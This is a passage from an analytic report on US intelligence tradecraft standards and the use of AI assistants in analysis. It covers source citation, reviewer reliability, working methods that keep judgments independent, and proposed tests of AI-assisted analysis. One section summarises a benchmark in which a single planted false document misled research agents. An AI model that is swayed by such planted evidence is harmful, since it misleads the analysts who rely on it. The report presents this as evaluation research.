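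ICD 206 also strongly encourages, but does not require, a "source summary statement" that describes the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. It should identify the most important sources and state which of them corroborate or contradict one another. This is the best protection against source collapse in the US rules.

Analysts can cite every report correctly and still miss that several came from the same source. They must take their descriptions of secret sources from the original reports, and an endnote may identify only the agency that published a report or the country whose service supplied it. If the collectors don't reveal that 30 reports came from one informant, the endnotes won't show it, even if all 30 are correct. Analysts had the same difficulty with CIA reports before the Iraq war.

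The endnotes also show little about how the analyst searched. ICD 206 discourages exhaustive lists of sources, and analysts may not add references merely to show how widely they looked. This keeps assessments readable, but if an assistant ranked the reports, the reader can't tell whether the analyst rejected an uncited report or never saw it because it ranked low.

Other parts of the directive would help someone compare assessments. Agencies must keep each covered assessment with its full sourcing and submit a copy to a central library. If an assessment cites something that might disappear, such as a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. This rule also fits a cited conversation with an AI assistant, though ODNI presumably had conversations between people in mind in 2015. Outsiders can't make these comparisons, because agencies remove the sourcing before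 they release an assessment to the public.

ODNI addressed AI more directly in December 2024 with ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk reports that the new standard covers both assessments based only on open sources and those that combine several kinds of intelligence.

According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because the same model can give different results with different prompts or settings. In a sample citation from Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence tools, the prompt includes an instruction to cite *National Geographic*, so a reader can see that the user steered the answer towards one publisher.

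Under the standard, if a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what changes the provider made. This comes close to requiring source lineage. It would reveal when two commercial feeds resell the same social media posts, as long as the sellers disclose where they got them. It would be less effective against a campaign to plant information, because the organisers deliberately hide the common origin.

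The standards are less clear about what analysts must disclose when an assistant only finds documents. If an analyst reads the dozen reports the assistant ranked highest and cites them correctly, the endnotes may not mention the assistant. ICD 206 defines a source broadly enough to include anything that "affects" the basis for the analysis, but it requires an endnote only when the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one.

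ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could close some of this gap. It requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206, and to keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI. Recipients should be told when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

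ICD 505 also calls for a central registry of the agencies' AI models. The registry could help a reviewer check whether two agencies that reached the same conclusion had access to the same model, but the directive doesn't require it to record which assessments a model contributed to. Free public tools that an agency uses unmodified are exempt from nearly all of these rules. For analytic bias, ICD 505 refers readers to ICD 203, whose tradecraft standards predate modern AI assistants.

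The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should be expanded to cover the data given to an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. ICS 206-01 already covers part of this for open sources. Recording the choice of model may be the most useful addition for detecting shared errors, because a reader could then see whether several agencies had relied on the same one.

### Whether reviewers give the same scores

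ODNI gives the agencies criteria for rating assessments against the standards. *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2019) identifies three assumptions behind this system: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested how reliably people can score reports against ICD 203. Fifteen people used a scoring guide based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had been trained and had practised scoring to a common level, individual raters' scores had poor reliability, while averages of several raters' scores had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each assessment and expected real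 problems to be harder to score than invented ones.

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports, with the remainder coming from the raters. Suppose it is 0.35 for one rater. Averaging the scores of k raters who err separately leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k, so

reliability of the average = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65/k).

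Three raters would raise the reliability of the scores to about 0.62, and 15 would raise it to about 0.89. With only one rater per assessment, a difference between two assessments' scores may reflect the raters more than the assessments.

Pooling reviewers' scores, like pooling analysts' estimates, doesn't remove shared errors. If three reviewers all score drafts using the same AI assistant, and it gives credit for flimsy alternatives, the calculated reliability could be close to 1 even though all three scores are wrong. Reliable scores also don't establish the third assumption, since a well-argued assessment can still reach the wrong conclusion.

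Part of the disagreement between raters probably comes from the wording of the standards. The nine standards use "must" only for rules on how to write about probability and confidence. Nearly everything else is what an assessment "should" do, sometimes only "as appropriate". Anyone can check whether a sentence mixes likelihood with confidence, but judging whether an alternative is plausible takes knowledge of the country, and judging whether an assessment used all the available sources takes knowledge of what the analyst left out. Accuracy may be impossible to score until the outcome is known.

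The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with the standards. Current models can easily catch forbidden wording or a missing section on alternatives, and they can criticise an argument. But they can also write the missing section in seconds. If every analyst accepts the same suggested paragraph, scores for analysis of alternatives will rise across the agency even as its analysts consider a narrower range of hypotheses.

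### The CIA withdraws 19 reports

The most prominent recent use of the standards was both political and professional. On 20 February 2026, Director Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products, according to the CIA (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports published over the previous decade. An internal review led by Deputy Director Ellis also found that they did not meet the tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration.

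The CIA released redacted versions of three reports. They concerned women in white violent extremism, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Ratcliffe said they fell short of the impartiality the agency must uphold.

Withdrawing a biased report makes sense because analysts may build later judgments on it. But the CIA's statement didn't include scores or explain which tradecraft standards each report had failed. The CIA described the three reports as departing from "the President's expectations" of independence, and it is awkward to cite a president's expectations when enforcing a rule against political influence. The reviewers could have made a stronger case by mixing the 19 reports with similar ones and having several raters score them all without knowing which were under suspicion.

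Critics accuse the administration of politicising intelligence more generally. Just Security reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy in 2025, within days of the release of an assessment the council had produced. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said they were removed for "politicizing intelligence". Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that silence is the only way to keep their jobs. If so, fear could make analysts' assessments converge, whatever AI tools they use.

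ICD 203 hasn't settled such disputes. An opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) describes a review of the intelligence assessment that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The review raised concerns about speed and sourcing but found the assessment "robust and consistent" with the directive. Gabbard still publicly presented the assessment as part of a treasonous plot.

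Reviews of this kind could also affect AI tools. ICD 203 requires agencies to use their evaluation results to improve analyst training, and an agency might reasonably use examples from the same evaluations to instruct an automated checker. The checker would then apply the reviewers' idea of bias to every draft, even if that idea was mistaken.

### What Congress has changed

The US Congress has responded mainly to the concern about politics. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), enacted in December 2025, requires a yearly survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence agencies. For two years, five organisations, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must also run their own surveys. These must cover perceived bias or politicisation, the kinds of products most prone to it, and whether staff had reported their concerns.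 The law doesn't require questions about AI or shared sources.

The same law requires separate training that covers how to report problems with the ICD 203 standards, and a yearly list of the products that staff have complained about. Its sections on AI include security guidance, the use of publicly available models on classified systems, and a ban on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

On 20 May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to approve a bill that would go further. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write most of ICD 203 into law, replacing "should" with "shall" in many places. Most assessments would need a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments. Assessments under 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt.

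ICD 203 states that an assessment should acknowledge significant contrary information. The bill would require analysts to consider such information, but its matching rule on argument wouldn't require them to mention it. ICD 203 could still require them to, since the bill lets the director issue stricter guidance.

The bill would have the intelligence community's chief AI officer review the rules for labelling information that AI has generated or modified, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It also calls for guidance on AI agents and advance notice to Congress of novel uses of AI.

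The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) describes increased funding for advanced AI models and further evaluation of AI for open-source work, but doesn't mention analytic standards. Neither bill appears to have become law. The 2026 provisions passed as part of that year's defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying on the 2027 defence bill in October, when it sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees.

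If the Senate version passes, agency heads will have to develop metrics for how well their staff follow the standards, and use those metrics to evaluate individual analysts and inform Congress. Scores from a single rater would be a poor basis for decisions about an analyst's career.

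## Working methods meant to keep judgments independent

By the time reviewers score an assessment, any shared sources and assumptions are already in the text. Agencies can also act earlier by changing who argues against a draft, how analysts compare explanations, when they open the assistant, and which models and reports each analyst uses. Researchers have tested several of these methods, and the oldest have not done especially well.

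### Assigned dissent

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to challenge its research division's assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers wrote papers arguing the opposite of the division's conclusions and sent them straight to senior decision-makers. They also wrote about drastic changes for the worse that nobody expected.

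The CIA's Red Cell had a looser mandate. George Tenet created it just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to write short, speculative papers that would make senior officials uncomfortable. Robert Ovelmen, an analyst who joined the agency in 1980, soon became its co-chief, according to The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

Neither unit prevented its country's next major intelligence failure. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate, yet nobody assigned a devil's advocate to challenge the estimate. The Israeli office was still operating when Hamas attacked in October 2023. The units may still have helped, since nobody can count the surprises they averted, but no published trial appears to have measured whether either one made assessments more accurate.

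Laboratory evidence suggests that assigning a devil's advocate is less effective than having a sincere dissenter. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member was told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to produce more and better ideas. Role-played dissent sometimes led people to think up further arguments for what they already believed.

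An objection is also weak evidence of error if the person making it was told to object. Suppose a fifth of an agency's assessments are wrong, and its devil's advocate objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. An objection should then raise a minister's estimate of the chance of error only from 20% to 21%. If an ordinary analyst objects to 40% of wrong assessments and 10% of right ones, that analyst's objection should raise the estimate to 50%. The devil's advocate may still have good arguments, but the minister has to read them to judge whether they are.

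An AI assistant can write an opposing memo in a minute, without the career risk a human dissenter might face. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people questioned a model that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. They chose the right answer 51% of the time beforehand and 49% afterwards. By contrast, Tsuchiya and Baba found that one dissenting AI on a panel of three helped people keep a correct first answer. That AI had reached a different conclusion rather than being assigned one, which makes it closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter.

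A human devil's advocate unit needs some of an agency's most experienced officers. An AI devil's advocate requires only a few minutes of reading, but it will probably become a formality. Analysts could paste in its objection and answer it in a sentence, and every desk might be answering the same objection.

### Competing hypotheses

The best-known structured analytic technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, because people easily find support for what they already believe. For the missile, the table might look like this:

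| Evidence | Deployment | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the missile on its launcher | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Intercepted call: crews go home in ten days | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Photograph showing no fuel trucks | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Informant: live warheads have arrived | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The photograph of the missile is consistent with a deployment, an exercise or a bluff, so it can't help the analyst choose among them, however striking it is. Deployment ranks last because it has two pieces of evidence against it and the others have one each. Nothing in the table separates an exercise from a bluff, so the analyst's next request to collectors is for evidence that would.

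But counting conflicts gives each one equal weight. The informant's report might be ten times as likely if a deployment is coming as under either alternative, while the call and the missing trucks are each half as likely. If the three explanations started out equally likely and the reports are independent, deployment gets 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 parts to 1 for each alternative. That gives it a probability of 2.5 / 4.5, or about 56%, making it the most probable explanation even though the table ranks it last.

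Source collapse also distorts the table. If a news story and another agency's report both repeat the informant's claim and each gets its own row, the exercise and bluff hypotheses each have three items against them. The deployment hypothesis then moves from last place to first, although the agency has learned nothing new.

Trials with intelligence analysts found little benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not on a task with a known answer. Analysts trained in it skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what you already believe) was mixed. The technique may also have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

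In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts using no set method were slightly more accurate than newly trained analysts using the technique, though the trained group was better at recognising useful information. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, helped far more and reduced the average error by 61%.

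These tasks tested how analysts weigh evidence more than how they think of explanations, so the technique may still be useful for prompting people to consider a bluff. The gain from pooling would have been smaller if one assistant had filled in every analyst's table.

AI models can apply such techniques quickly, but doing so doesn't always improve their answers. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HypoArena, a test with 988 cases from six fields. The cases came from documents such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed explanations or predictions worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 techniques, including competing hypotheses and structured brainstorming. An AI judge compared the answers in pairs, and its overall ranking of the models closely matched that of human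 experts.

With the techniques, nine models received higher average ratings and six received lower ones. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of 58, on a scale where more than 300 points separated the best and worst models. Results by field were more consistent:

| Field | Models that improved with the techniques (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Accident investigation | 12 |
| Financial analysis | 11 |
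| IT failures | 10 |
| Machine learning research | 5 |
| Social science | 4 |
| Biomedical science | 2 |

The instructions may explain the split. Models had to give a single hypothesis in the three scientific fields but could give several in the other three, which left more room for techniques that generate alternatives. Models sometimes worked out a range of explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer, a problem that Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. Answering intelligence questions is more like investigating an accident than designing a biology experiment, so the top half of the table is more relevant.

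Even without the techniques, three models produced hypotheses that ranked higher than those drawn from the experts' documents. An assistant could therefore be a good source of explanations that an analyst had missed. But the ratings measured how well grounded, distinct and useful the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. The techniques also gave the models extra steps, which may account for some of the gains.

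An assistant saves most of the time it takes to fill in a large table by hand, but the likely problem is that it gives every desk the same columns. HypoArena did not test whether the techniques made different models' hypotheses more alike.

### Judging first and pooling later

A simpler change is to have the analyst write down a judgment and a list of sources before seeing the assistant's. Someone then combines the two. *Beyond AI advice* tests a version of this for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

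If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right about 83% of the time:

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826.

This is what a majority vote among all three would achieve, but the second person is needed only in the 38% of cases where the first two disagree.

The researchers simulated the method by recombining answers that people and AI systems had already given in ten datasets. It beat AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 overall). It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

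The advantage came from cases where the AI was right. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people receiving advice switched to a correct answer. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, much less often than people receiving advice did.

Overall, judging separately was 10.4 points more accurate than using the AI's advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, judging separately would be more accurate on average whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time. An agency facing an adversary who plants misleading evidence should be more cautious, because a good deception could fool the AI and both people.

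The method works better when the tiebreaker is more accurate. When the researchers sorted people into thirds by accuracy, the method did slightly worse than AI advice with a tiebreaker from the bottom third and 6 to 17 points better with one from the top third. Senior analysts should therefore break ties and leave the first judgments to juniors, who would also get practice at forming their own views.

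These results come from simulations, not from a live trial. In a real office, the first analyst might try less hard, knowing that someone else will settle any disagreement. Intelligence questions also rarely have yes-or-no answers, so the tiebreaker might have to compare two written arguments.

The study did not cover source lists, but keeping them separate should also help. Suppose an analyst finds 12 relevant reports and the assistant finds 15, with six on both lists. Together they have 21. The assistant found half of the analyst's reports, so if the two searches were unrelated, it probably found about half of all the relevant reports. That implies there are about 30, of which about nine are still missing. If both searches tend to find the same prominent reports, the number missing is higher. The estimate is worthless if the analyst saw the assistant's list before searching.

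Recording the first judgment takes time, but software can help. The Cipher Brief notes that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed are usually left out of the finished document, and that AI tools could record such steps quickly. The record protects independence only if the analyst makes it before opening the assistant. Under a deadline, analysts will be tempted to read the assistant's answer before writing their own judgment. Edmondson's concern that platforms reward speed applies here, because skipping the independent judgment would save time without making the finished text look any worse. An agency could have the software lock the assistant's answer until the analyst has saved a judgment, though analysts could still ask a different assistant.

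### Debate

AI safety researchers first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. An analyst could use the same method to test a draft.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and eight AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about claims on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, to see whether debate corrected it.

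The accuracy of human judges who heard a debate rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant improvement, while the accuracy of those who heard only one side did not improve. But the debate judges started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison. The percentages imply that there were about 92 judges in one condition and 80 in the other. With so few people, the gap between the final scores, 58% and 49%, could easily be due to chance.

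Pooling the judges' separate answers helped more. A vote that gave extra weight to confident judges raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%. Talking to one another after the debate did not improve the judges' individual accuracy, which was 63% before a discussion of three to ten minutes and 62% after it.

AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. All these judges are well behind today's best models, which might do better.

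Requiring panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When these panels did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. With discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but it did not improve in panels of seven copies. This fits the earlier evidence that mixed groups of models gain more from discussion than copies do.

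For an agency, the best use of debate is probably to have several people read the arguments, record their answers separately and vote. This takes each person a few minutes. If the method fails, it will probably be because of what the debaters have in common. Two copies of one model, searching the same files, can't bring up an engineer's report that neither retrieved. Someone also has to choose the two answers they will defend, and even an excellent debate between "deployment" and "exercise" might never mention a decoy.

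### Dividing models and sources

Team members could also use different assistants. In the earlier example of ten analysts who moved halfway towards one assistant's estimate, the variance of their average rose from 0.28 to 0.32. If the analysts are divided equally among several assistants of the same accuracy, the result depends on how closely the assistants' errors correlate:

| Number of assistants | Variance if their errors are unrelated | Variance if their errors correlate at 0.6 |
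|---|---|---|
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Five | 0.12 | 0.24 |

One assistant leaves the team slightly worse off than having none, but adding a second whose errors are unrelated to the first's leaves it much better off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second assistant barely brings the team back to where it would have been without any. Above about 0.68, the team's average is worse with two assistants than with none. An agency would need to measure this correlation on the kinds of questions it handles before paying for a second vendor.

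Giving analysts different collections of sources may keep their judgments more independent than giving them different models, because two models that read the same dozen reports can both be misled by them. Martin's distinction between observing for decision-makers and interpreting for them could also guide what analysts delegate to AI. A team might let AI assistants do much of the searching and translating, with a different tool or collection for each member, and leave the interpretation to people. If one member's search missed a report, another's could still find it.

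Dividing the sources has a serious drawback, however. It recreates the conditions of Stasser and Titus's experiment, in which groups tended not to discuss facts that only one member knew. Some clues also appear only when one person can compare two documents. For example, only someone who had both the Niger forgeries and the earlier reports could see that the wrong weekday pointed to a common origin.

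Teams can reduce this risk by exchanging written lists of facts before they discuss conclusions, and by having one member read everything after the others have recorded their judgments. This takes longer than working from a shared file, and one person may not be able to read everything on a large subject. If that member relies on an assistant's summary, the whole team will again miss whatever the assistant leaves out.

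## Turning the standards into tests of AI-assisted analysis

An agency that gives its analysts different assistants and sources still has to find out whether the change helps. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence office, asks how to verify that a language model meets ICD 203's requirements on objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. It notes that a model can produce different outputs from the same input and may invent sources. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper showing that a system fully met such a standard, with every claim traceable, confidence well calibrated and disagreements between sources clearly stated.

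An examiner can hide a flaw or a fact in a file, give the file to an AI assistant or to an analyst using one, and check how the resulting analysis handles it. Because the examiner already knows the answer, the result depends much less on a rater's opinion. The pass marks below are suggestions, not official thresholds.

| Requirement | Test material | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | File in which several reports share a hidden origin | Origins found; rise in probability when copies are added | 9 in 10 origins; rise of at most 2.5 points |
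| All available sources | Collection with a pre-set list of relevant documents | Share of the list found | 80%, including every essential document |
| Uncertainty and accuracy | Questions with outcomes still unknown | Brier score | Better than base rates and any forecast supplied |
| Assumptions | File with a gap that only an assumption can fill | Assumptions labelled, with the effect if false | 9 in 10 |
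| Alternatives | New or disguised case | True explanation among the first five listed | More often than analysts without AI |
| Contrary information | File with one credible dissent | Dissent and its source present in the summary | 19 in 20 |
| Change | Earlier assessment plus reports that should alter it | Change reported, with the reason | 9 in 10 |
| Political independence | Same file, requested by officials with opposite preferences | Difference in probability | At most 2.5 points |

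Relevance, clarity and the value of a chart have no hidden answer to find, so they still need several human raters.

Because an assistant's answers vary, one run of each file is not enough. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the examiner needs about 32 runs of each version to measure a change with a standard error of 1.25 points. Using many different files is even better, since an assistant might do well on a single file by luck.

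### Finding a shared origin and acting on it

Suppose the missile file includes a cable, a newspaper story, an allied service's summary and a think-tank note, all of which trace to one informant who says live warheads have arrived. The examiner first asks the assistant which reports share an origin. In separate sessions, the assistant then estimates the chance of a deployment, first from the cable alone and then from all four reports. The second estimate should be barely higher than the first. A third version of the file replaces the three repeats with reports from three other people who independently saw the warheads. The estimate from this version should be clearly higher than from the cable alone, so an assistant that ignores extra reports will fail.

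The examiner needs both the question about origins and the estimates, because models can recognise a shared origin and then disregard it. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, so medicine provides useful examples. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical claims, each with a first report from a trial. In three cases they asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, and the model was right in all ten attempts per case. But when they added a later paper from the original trial and asked for an overall judgment, the model counted that paper as independent support in all five attempts per case. In each of two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none. Five cases are too few to estimate how often models do this, but they show that an assistant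 that double-counts could pass if the examiner asked only about origins.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising information and using it in tests of thirteen models. Several could almost always tell which of two sources had the better record, yet swapping the records changed their choices by between 0 and 100 percentage points. Changing whether reports were independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better record every time, which may have left little room for independence to affect its choices.

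How far the estimate should rise depends on what the repeats add. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact answers for an artificial case in which each report is right 65% of the time. They defined dependence as the correlation between whether two reports from one source are right. It is 0 if the reports err separately and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If both answers start out equally likely and one source produces three agreeing reports, their figures imply these probabilities:

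| Dependence | Correct probability after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% |

Three officers interviewing the same informant might fall in the middle. One officer can mishear without affecting the others, but a lie by the informant misleads all three. A newspaper story that only repeats the cable belongs in the bottom row.

Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, which was to tell the models to count each source once. When reports from the same source erred separately, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each followed the instruction almost perfectly in 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, so answers that had been almost exactly right were now typically off by about 21 points. The instruction made the answers of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, worse when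 reports erred separately and better when they were pure repeats. An examiner should therefore score how close the assistant's estimate is to the correct one, not how well it obeys a rule about sources.

Copies of a report often sway models much more than they should. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports they were given. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

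| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models clearly treated copies as confirmation, and the note didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail for a different reason, because it accepted almost any single report as true. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. With the note, however, it labelled most of the claims false, and a claim isn't false just because it has only one source. When it could answer "unsure", it always did. Examiners should therefore ask for a probability, or at least allow "unsure". All four models are well behind today's best.

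Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), copies moved the answers by more than the permitted margin, whether 2.5 or 10 points, in all eight combinations of model and subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models that preferred a government source to a social media account reversed that preference when the account's claim appeared twice. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), rephrased versions of the same evidence swayed models more than distinct documents did.

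The hidden copies in a test file should be reworded too, because software easily catches plain ones. Metales and colleagues found that a standard text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three AI models had rewritten. Test files also need control cases. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes eight in which a source-tracing system must not credit corroboration, including one where two reports share an upstream source.

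### Missing documents and lost dissent

To test whether an assistant uses all available sources, experts first search a document collection thoroughly and agree on a list of relevant reports. For the missile, they might pick 20 reports out of 2,000 and mark five as essential. If the first 30 reports the assistant returns include 14 of the 20, it scores 70%. Counting only the first 30 stops the assistant from scoring well by returning everything. Several experts should build the list with different search tools, because a list built with one tool will omit whatever that tool misses.

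*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) could reduce the work of testing AI-assisted analysis. It has 5,525 questions about published geopolitical reports and links each question to the passages its answer cites. Models may have been trained on these reports, so the examiner should score the passages the models retrieve as well as their answers.

An AI system can give the right answer after an incomplete search. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which are AI systems that search repeatedly before answering, on 100 invented business questions. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. No single record gives the answer, but two chains of records each lead to it. In one run, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly but retrieved a complete chain for only 45, so it gave at least 36 right answers without one.

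The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well before. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one truthful record every time, but it made fewer searches (an average of 4.5, down from 7.1) and found a complete chain for only 16 questions.

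With the false document present, GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 100. A general reminder to verify evidence raised its score to 28, and specific advice to check summaries against records raised it to between 64 and 67. When the researchers gave the model every record directly, it scored 91 despite the false document. Much of the problem was therefore that it stopped searching too soon. An analyst could have similar trouble when a confidently worded news summary contradicts scattered shipping logs and intercepts.

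The test for contrary information uses a file in which most reports agree and one credible report does not. For example, nine reports might point to a deployment, while a speaker on an intercepted call says the crews are going home in ten days. The assistant summarises the file on one page, and the examiner checks whether the summary includes the call and its source, and whether the stated probability takes the call into account. In a second version, a baseless rumour replaces the call, and the assistant may leave it out.

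Examiners should also summarise the summaries, since reports are summarised repeatedly as they move up an agency. If a dissent survives each of three rounds 90% of the time, it reaches the top only 73% of the time. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), another test of research agents, includes questions about conflicts between sources. Its reference answers record whether independent sources agree or differ, or whether there is only one source. Examiners could label their own files in the same way.

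### Listing the explanation that proves true

To test whether the assistant considers alternatives, the examiner gives it a case without the ending and asks for up to five explanations, each with a probability. The main score is how often the list includes the true explanation. Without a limit, an assistant could succeed by listing everything imaginable. If experts think 20 explanations are plausible, five picked at random would include the true one 25% of the time, so a useful assistant has to do much better. The probability it gives the true explanation shows whether it treated that explanation as a serious possibility or an afterthought.

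Unlike HypoArena's ratings, this score depends on which explanation is true. It also works for real events, because an agency can save the explanations its analysts list today for a troop movement and check them once the reason becomes known. For a team, the examiner should count how often at least one member listed the true explanation. If an assistant gave every analyst the same five ideas, it could raise each analyst's score while lowering the team's count.

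### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Analysts get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes that a deployment is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to be safe, raises the expected score to 0.25. To be scored this way, analysts have to record a number as well as the official term, because each term covers a wide range of probabilities.

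The questions must concern events that happen after both the models' training and the forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that tests on resolved questions are prone to leaks, and many studies that claimed to beat top forecasters on such tests acknowledge the problem. A search tool can also leak the answer by returning a page from after the event.

An agency also needs many questions to compare accuracy scores. If two assistants differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the agency needs about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that in forecasting tournaments, people's accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their accuracy in the next, but at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast. An agency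 can therefore learn who forecasts well, but it needs more than one assessment to do so.

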